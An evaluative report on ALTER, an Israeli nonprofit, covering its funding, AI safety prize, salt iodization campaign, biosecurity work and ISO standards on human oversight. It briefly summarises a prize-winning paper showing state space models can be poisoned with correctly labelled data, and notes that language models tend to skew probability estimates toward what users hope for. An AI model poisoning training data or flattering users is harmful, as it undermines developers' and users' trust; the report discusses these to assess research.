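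ALTER had narrow support within SFF. The three evaluators on the Freedom Track, one of two specialised panels, recommended all $82,000, and the main panel of six recommended nothing for ALTER.

| Funder | Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 2021 | $5,000 | Legal and accounting costs |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2021 | $70,000 | Manheim's salary and setting up ALTER |
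| SFF | 2022 | $400,000 | General support |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | $320,000, mostly returned | Operations, policy, conferences and regrants |
| Lightspeed Grants and SFF | 2023 | $339,900 | $316,900 for mathematical research, the rest more flexible |
| RAND | From 2024 | No figure from ALTER | Contract research |
| ARIA, through Ashgro | From 2024 | No figure from ALTER | Kosoy's research and some management |
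| SFF | 2024 | Small, no figure from ALTER | Speculation grant |
| Open Philanthropy | 2025 | No figure from ALTER | AI policy |
| SFF | 2025 | $60,000, plus up to $22,000 in matching | AI policy, according to ALTER |

Tallinn gave about $800,000 of the money in this table, or roughly four-fifths of the listed grant money that ALTER did not have to return. His true share is smaller, because that fraction leaves out Open Philanthropy and both contracts. Even so, ALTER has depended heavily on him, and his money reached it through two programmes.

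By mid-2026 the RAND work had ended and ALTER again relied mainly on grants. ALTER said it had funding "tentatively through the end of 2028" if it could finalise new grants for its basic budget. Most of the money was to come from SFF's matching grants and from Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025). Kosoy's team had separate funding until about the end of 2027.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's cumulative list has no entry for ALTER in its 2026 round. This is consistent with ALTER's account, since ALTER received a speculation grant in 2024 without appearing on that year's list. But the 2028 date depends on grants that the fund's published recommendations do not confirm. The date also covers only ALTER's existing work, since ALTER was still looking for money to hire more people for AIxBio and international AI policy.

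## What ALTER has done in Israel and internationally

ALTER has tried to build a research field in Israel by finding people who could work on catastrophic risks and helping them start. It has also tried to influence policy abroad, mostly by attending treaty meetings, drafting technical standards and writing papers for policymakers. It did some of both from its first year, though policy work gradually became its main focus.

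### The conference and the coworking days

ALTER's first large project was the AI Safety Israel Conference, a meeting for academics held at the Technion in October 2022. According to the Technion, Manheim organised it with Erez Firt, a philosopher who directed the Technion and University of Haifa's joint centre for the humanities and AI. The speakers included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI. His presence probably helped, because academics unfamiliar with ALTER would have known the book.

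ALTER later called the conference "successful in raising the profile of AI safety" in Israel, but gave no attendance figures or survey results. The one concrete result it identified was meeting its first AI safety fellow, Ram Rachum, who then helped to organise a London conference on rebellion and disobedience in AI. One fellow is a small result, but ALTER could afford very few, so the number of fellows is a poor measure of how many other people became interested. ALTER had planned to spend some of its 2022 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund on more such conferences, but has not reported organising another.

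ALTER's smaller activities took place around the office it shared with EA Israel. It helped start an Israeli round of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on the risks of advanced AI, and planned another for 2023. It also hosted a closed question-and-answer session for 20 people with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was one of the first to argue that AI could destroy humanity.

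ALTER shares the credit for much of this. EA Israel (2023) wrote that it had organised the AI safety coworking day, and that a member of its community ran the reading group, which had entered two AI safety hackathons. ALTER claimed only to have "encouraged" the coworking day. By December 2023, several of the people involved had applied for outside funding to continue, and at least one had received it. This funding is better evidence of a growing field than attendance, because an outside funder had to find the person's plans convincing.

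### The war

The war that began in October 2023 interrupted nearly everything ALTER did in Israel. In December 2023 ALTER reported that its work on infectious disease policy, the Biological Weapons Convention and salt was at a "near-complete standstill" because the government was focused almost entirely on the war. The coworking days and the reading group had stopped too.

A year later the coworking days had still not resumed, although people were discussing it. ALTER blamed the war and its own lack of money to support promising researchers. By then EA Israel was running a better-funded effort than ALTER's to bring Israelis into the field. Open Philanthropy was supporting that work, which covered AI and cybersecurity, and ALTER was offering to help the participants find careers.

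The war affected ALTER's work abroad less, because Manheim could still write papers and contribute to foreign committees. Within about seven months of the war's start, he began consulting for RAND and ALTER joined the American government's consortium on AI safety. So the war hastened the move towards international work, but it wasn't the only cause. Manheim had attended a Biological Weapons Convention conference before the war, and ALTER doubted that Israeli AI regulation would matter much, even after meeting some of the people responsible for it in the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

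### The research prize

ALTER returned to field-building in 2025 with a cheaper method, the annual Israeli AI Safety Research Prize, which it set up with the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence. Entries for the first round closed on 31 December 2025, and the academics Reuth Mirsky, Sarah Keren and Scott Aaronson agreed to do the final review.

The association (IAAI) lists Yonatan Slutzky, Yotam Alexander, Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen as the first winners, for *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned With Clean Labels*. Structured state space models are a type of neural network that can process long sequences with less computation than the transformers behind most chatbots. When trained on suitable examples, these networks tend to learn a rule that also works on new ones. The paper shows that adding certain examples to the training data can destroy this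 tendency even when every label is correct, so checking for wrong labels would not reveal the problem.

One of two honourable mentions went to a paper on hidden bias in language models. Many bias tests ask multiple-choice questions, such as whether a nurse is a man or a woman, and count "cannot be determined" as the fair answer. The Technion's *Congratulations to Rom Himelstein and Amit Levi* (2026) explains that the researchers got models to answer instead of refusing, and found substantial stereotypes that the usual tests had missed. The other honourable mention went to a method for assessing how well language models handle information security.

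None of the three is mainly about catastrophes, so the prize covers a broader range of AI safety than ALTER's founding aim did. That may be sensible, because few academics in Israel work on extinction risks and a narrower prize could have attracted hardly any entries. ALTER announced the prize only in the second half of 2025, which left researchers little time to start new work for it, so the first round can't show that the prize produces new research. The second round, which closes on 30 December 2026, will be a slightly better test. The prize has received some outside attention. The Technion called it the "Israeli National AI Safety Research Award", though its notice did not mention ALTER.

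### Iodine in salt

ALTER's longest-running project in Israel is about iodine deficiency, not AI. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, and a shortage during pregnancy can harm the baby's brain development. According to the Taub Center's *Iodine Deficiency* (2025), 62% of 1,023 Israeli children and 85% of 1,074 pregnant women surveyed had less iodine in their urine than the World Health Organization's recommended minimum. One likely reason is that Israel gets much of its drinking water by desalinating seawater, which leaves very little iodine in it.

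Others had identified the iodine problem and proposed iodizing salt before ALTER. In The Jerusalem Post's *Health Ministry lags behind Iran and PA in iodine fortification of salt*, the public health expert Theodore Tulchinsky recalled that a committee the ministry appointed in 1996 had recommended making iodized salt compulsory. The ministry accepted the recommendation but never carried it out. It later decided to push for a law itself, according to The Times of Israel's *Concerned by low iodine levels in desalinated water, Israel starts nationwide study*.

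According to EA Israel, three people from ALTER started the salt iodization campaign in 2022. The case for iodization was mostly its low cost. eJewishPhilanthropy reported that it costs around two cents per child per year, while ALTER estimated that iodine deficiency lowered the IQ of the median child born in Israel by an expected 4 points. That estimate is large, but even a tenth of that loss would be well worth preventing at two cents a year.

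By June 2023 the campaign had stalled. ALTER said the manufacturer seemed supportive but the Health Ministry had not made it a priority. The war then nearly stopped the campaign, but in May 2024 ALTER reported that it had continued as a small project.

On 23 December 2024 a bill that ALTER had worked on reached the Knesset. ALTER announced it as part of its project "to have Israel iodize table salt". The bill was almost certainly *הצעת חוק פיקוח על מחירי מצרכים ושירותים* (2024), Nissim Vaturi and Eli Dallal's proposed amendment to the law on price controls. Starting three months after the law's publication, it would have capped the price of iodized salt at the controlled price of ordinary salt, but it would not have required anyone to add iodine.

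A price cap could still have made a difference. In 2026 a kilogram of ordinary salt cost at most 2.09 shekels under price controls, while one brand's iodized salt cost at least 5.90 shekels for a 250-gram container, according to Ynetnews' *Israel to require iodized table salt as widespread deficiency raises health concerns*. The container accounts for part of that gap, since ordinary salt in the same packaging cost about as much. But under a cap, a company that could not recover the extra cost could sell less iodized salt, or none, and a requirement to iodize all table salt removes that option.

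Regulation by the Ministry of Health replaced the bill as the main route to requiring iodized salt. ALTER expected Manheim to speak at a Knesset meeting on 16 July 2025, and said the health and industry ministries had both signalled support for "universal iodization". But the Jerusalem Post's *Israel lags when it comes to requiring addition of iodine to salt* noted that the Knesset's Health Committee was raising the subject "yet again" and might not act. At the end of 2025, ALTER said it had got the Ministry of Health to commit to a regulation.

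In September 2026 the ministry made its plan public. The Jerusalem Post reported that household table salt would contain 30 milligrams of iodine per kilogram, while Ynetnews gave a range of 25 to 45 milligrams. These could both be right if 30 is the target and 25 to 45 is the permitted range. Ynetnews expected binding regulations within about two years, so no requirement was yet in force, and ALTER had been right to call its success "nominal" a few months earlier.

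The plan is also much narrower than universal iodization because it excludes coarse and speciality salt and all the salt used by the food industry. The World Health Organization recommends iodizing salt for food processing as well. The ministry estimates that Israelis add only about 15% of the salt they eat at home or while preparing food, and table salt makes up 85% to 90% of household purchases, so the rule would reach roughly 13% of the salt people eat. The ministry expects the rule to add about 45 micrograms of iodine a day, or 30% of the reference intake, which implies that an average person uses about 1.5 grams of household salt daily.

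ALTER's contribution to this is hard to judge. Neither newspaper mentioned ALTER in September 2026, and the ministry credited consultations with experts and a review of international data. The ministry had its own survey results and a 30-year-old recommendation, but these had not been enough to produce a rule. Its commitment came within months of a Knesset discussion that ALTER had spent years preparing for. ALTER may well have brought the decision forward without being the reason for it. Even that could matter a good deal, because each year without the rule affects another year's births.

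ALTER's salt iodization campaign is better understood as a worthwhile sideline than as a route to policy on catastrophes. The benefit to children is a strong reason to iodize salt, but it is a reason for a public health charity to do the work. ALTER says the campaign gave it access to lawmakers, which would connect the
work to its mission, but there is little evidence that this access helped. ALTER has not named a lawmaker who took up AI or pandemics after meeting it about salt. Manheim later worked with the Health Ministry on dangerous pathogens, but the contact came through a council that regulates research on them, and ALTER did not link the invitation to salt.

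### Biological weapons and pathogens designed with AI

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, and Israel has never joined it. ALTER wanted Israel to join, and talked to Israel's foreign ministry, Israeli academics and foreign delegations. Manheim and Rona Tobolsky also attended the convention's review conference in late 2022.

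The war put this on hold. In May 2024 ALTER argued that Israel's worse diplomatic position made a significant change "more plausible, rather than less" over the next few years, but did not explain why. A country under pressure might want to make a gesture to other governments, but it might equally be less willing to accept new limits on its defences. ALTER's later updates report no Israeli move towards joining. Manheim went to the convention's meeting in Geneva in December 2024, which failed because the member countries could not find anyone to chair it. He spent much of the long suspension talking with other people there about the obstacles to Israel's joining.

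Manheim's work for RAND dealt with a newer problem, the use of AI to design pathogens. RAND published his report on how that threat might develop in the second half of 2025, and he presented the work at a side event during the convention's meeting on 10 December. ALTER said the aim was to make the risk "concrete and decision-relevant for policymakers". RAND has its own reputation to protect and chose to publish the report, but ALTER has not said whether any government changed a policy because of it.

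ALTER meanwhile moved its other biosecurity work towards practical measures. It said in July 2025 that other organisations were turning a decade of ideas into engineering projects, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and making better protective equipment. ALTER's own project was on metagenomic surveillance, which means sequencing all the genetic material in patients' samples so that doctors can spot a pathogen nobody was looking for. Isabel Meusel led a paper on building such a network in Israel. She and her co-authors presented an analysis of the costs at a conference in 2024. The journal *Health Security* accepted the paper in 2025 and had published it by mid-2026. ALTER thinks Israel would make a useful pilot because it is small and has advanced hospitals and experts in computational genomics.

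ALTER also returned to Israeli policy through its work on AI and biology. At the annual seminar of the Health Ministry's council for research on disease agents, Manheim spoke about when to worry about people using AI for harm. The talk led to conversations about updating Israel's rules, but by mid-2026 the war had put much of that on hold as well.

### Standards for human oversight

In the first half of 2024, ALTER joined the AI safety consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. ALTER worked on the risk that AI models could help people make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and on what developers should report about their systems. Manheim gave the consortium a presentation on how sophisticated attackers might use AI in biology. ALTER hoped to inform companies and establish norms for testing, but did not expect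 NIST to impose standards.

The consortium's members cannot legally share most of its work, so outsiders cannot check ALTER's contribution. In July 2025, ALTER said that the change of president had slowed the work and left the consortium's status uncertain. It intended to continue, but its mid-2026 update does not mention the consortium.

ALTER's main standards project has been ISO/IEC 42105, an international guide to human oversight of AI systems, which Manheim joined as an author in 2024. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards through committees of national delegations. Once a committee has agreed on a text, member countries vote on it as a draft and can ask for technical changes. If they do, they usually vote again on a final draft, which they can only accept or reject. Countries were voting on the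 draft of ISO/IEC 42105 at the end of 2025, and it had reached the final draft stage by mid-2026.

Manheim worried that companies could satisfy a demand for oversight by just putting a person in charge. Suppose a bank's software rejects a thousand loan applications an hour and one employee has to approve every rejection. The employee has less than four seconds for each, so a human is "in the loop" but isn't really checking the decisions. Manheim and Aiden Homewood of GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy, wrote *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), which distinguishes oversight from control. Control roughly means being able to prevent or change what a system does before or while it acts. Oversight means setting the rules for the system, examining what it has done and correcting it. ALTER said developers should have to show that both are meaningfully present. It also said that one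 or the other is impossible for some kinds of system. Manheim presented the paper in January 2026 at a workshop of AAAI, a major AI conference.

A voluntary guide can matter if courts and regulators use it to decide what counts as good practice. ALTER thinks this is especially important for the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems without fully defining it. ALTER wrote that a technical report by the EU's Joint Research Centre expected ISO standards to define such terms. However, the Act legally presumes that companies comply if they follow standards from the European standards bodies, which can adopt an ISO text but don't have to.

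It is also hard to know what Manheim changed. Being an author of an ISO standard gave him a chance to influence it, but committees write these standards, and ALTER has not pointed to a passage in ISO/IEC 42105 that exists because of him. The same is true of the standards on generative AI and on reliability, where ALTER pressed for clearer statements about what reliability tests can't establish.

### An audit board and a survey of experts

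AI companies increasingly let outsiders test their models, but there is no agreed standard for a good audit. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim and his co-authors proposed a new international body to write one. ALTER released the paper as a preprint in the first half of 2024, and the journal *AI & Society* had published it by July 2025.

The authors argued that audit standards are credible only if the people writing them are independent of the companies, and useful only if the companies accept them. They wanted the board to be separate from government so it could change its rules quickly. ALTER thought leading AI companies would benefit too, because they could point to a single standard instead of facing vague "best practice" and different rules in every country.

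These aims conflict. If the board needs the companies' agreement to start work, they have a chance to weaken its rules, but without government backing it can't compel a company that refuses. ALTER recognised that getting started would be difficult. It asked for suggestions about who might host the board and said a large group of stakeholders would have to support it first. It has not reported that anyone has set up the board.

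Evals-Consensus has got further. It is a loose alliance of people and organisations trying to establish what experts agree on about evaluating AI models. Manheim, on secondment from ALTER, helped with its methods, contacts and fundraising, while others led the coalition and the review of existing research. The project used a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. This lets them change their minds without having to defer to the most senior person. By mid-2026 the experts had finished, and the project's members were writing up the results. Their review of existing research had been accepted for a workshop at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. ALTER hopes standards bodies will use the findings once the paper is published.

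### The 40% estimate

In mid-2026 ALTER cited the audit paper as "a recent example of our likely impact". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a new institution, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had promoted the idea. ALTER reported that language models estimated a 40% probability that the paper had "substantively informed" Hassabis's proposal, "directly or indirectly".

On its face, a 40% chance means that the paper probably did not inform the proposal, so "likely impact" overstates the estimate. "Directly or indirectly" is also broad enough to include an adviser who had read someone else's summary of the paper, and even then the proposal might have been much the same without it.

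A language model can help with such a question by comparing the two texts, checking that the paper came first and looking for an unusual idea that appears in both. But it has no access to what Hassabis and his staff read or discussed. It also has to estimate how many other people had suggested similar institutions, since a resemblance means little if the idea was already common.

A hypothetical example shows how much the answer depends on that judgement. Suppose there was a 5% chance, before anyone compared the texts, that this paper had informed the proposal. To raise the chance to 40%, the similarities would have to be about 13 times as likely if the paper had influenced the proposal as if it had not. A shared belief in independent audits would not be strong enough evidence for that, though a very specific shared design might be.

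ALTER did not say which models it asked, how it worded the question, or how much the answers varied. Models often give different probabilities when a user rephrases a question, and they tend to lean towards what the user seems to hope for. People could trust Manheim's probabilities as a superforecaster because someone checked them against what later happened. Nobody has a comparable record for language models guessing which papers influenced an executive, and the answer in this case may never come out.

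The estimate is a reasonable basis for ALTER to investigate further. A citation in the proposal, or an account from someone who helped write it, would be better evidence, but ALTER has reported neither.
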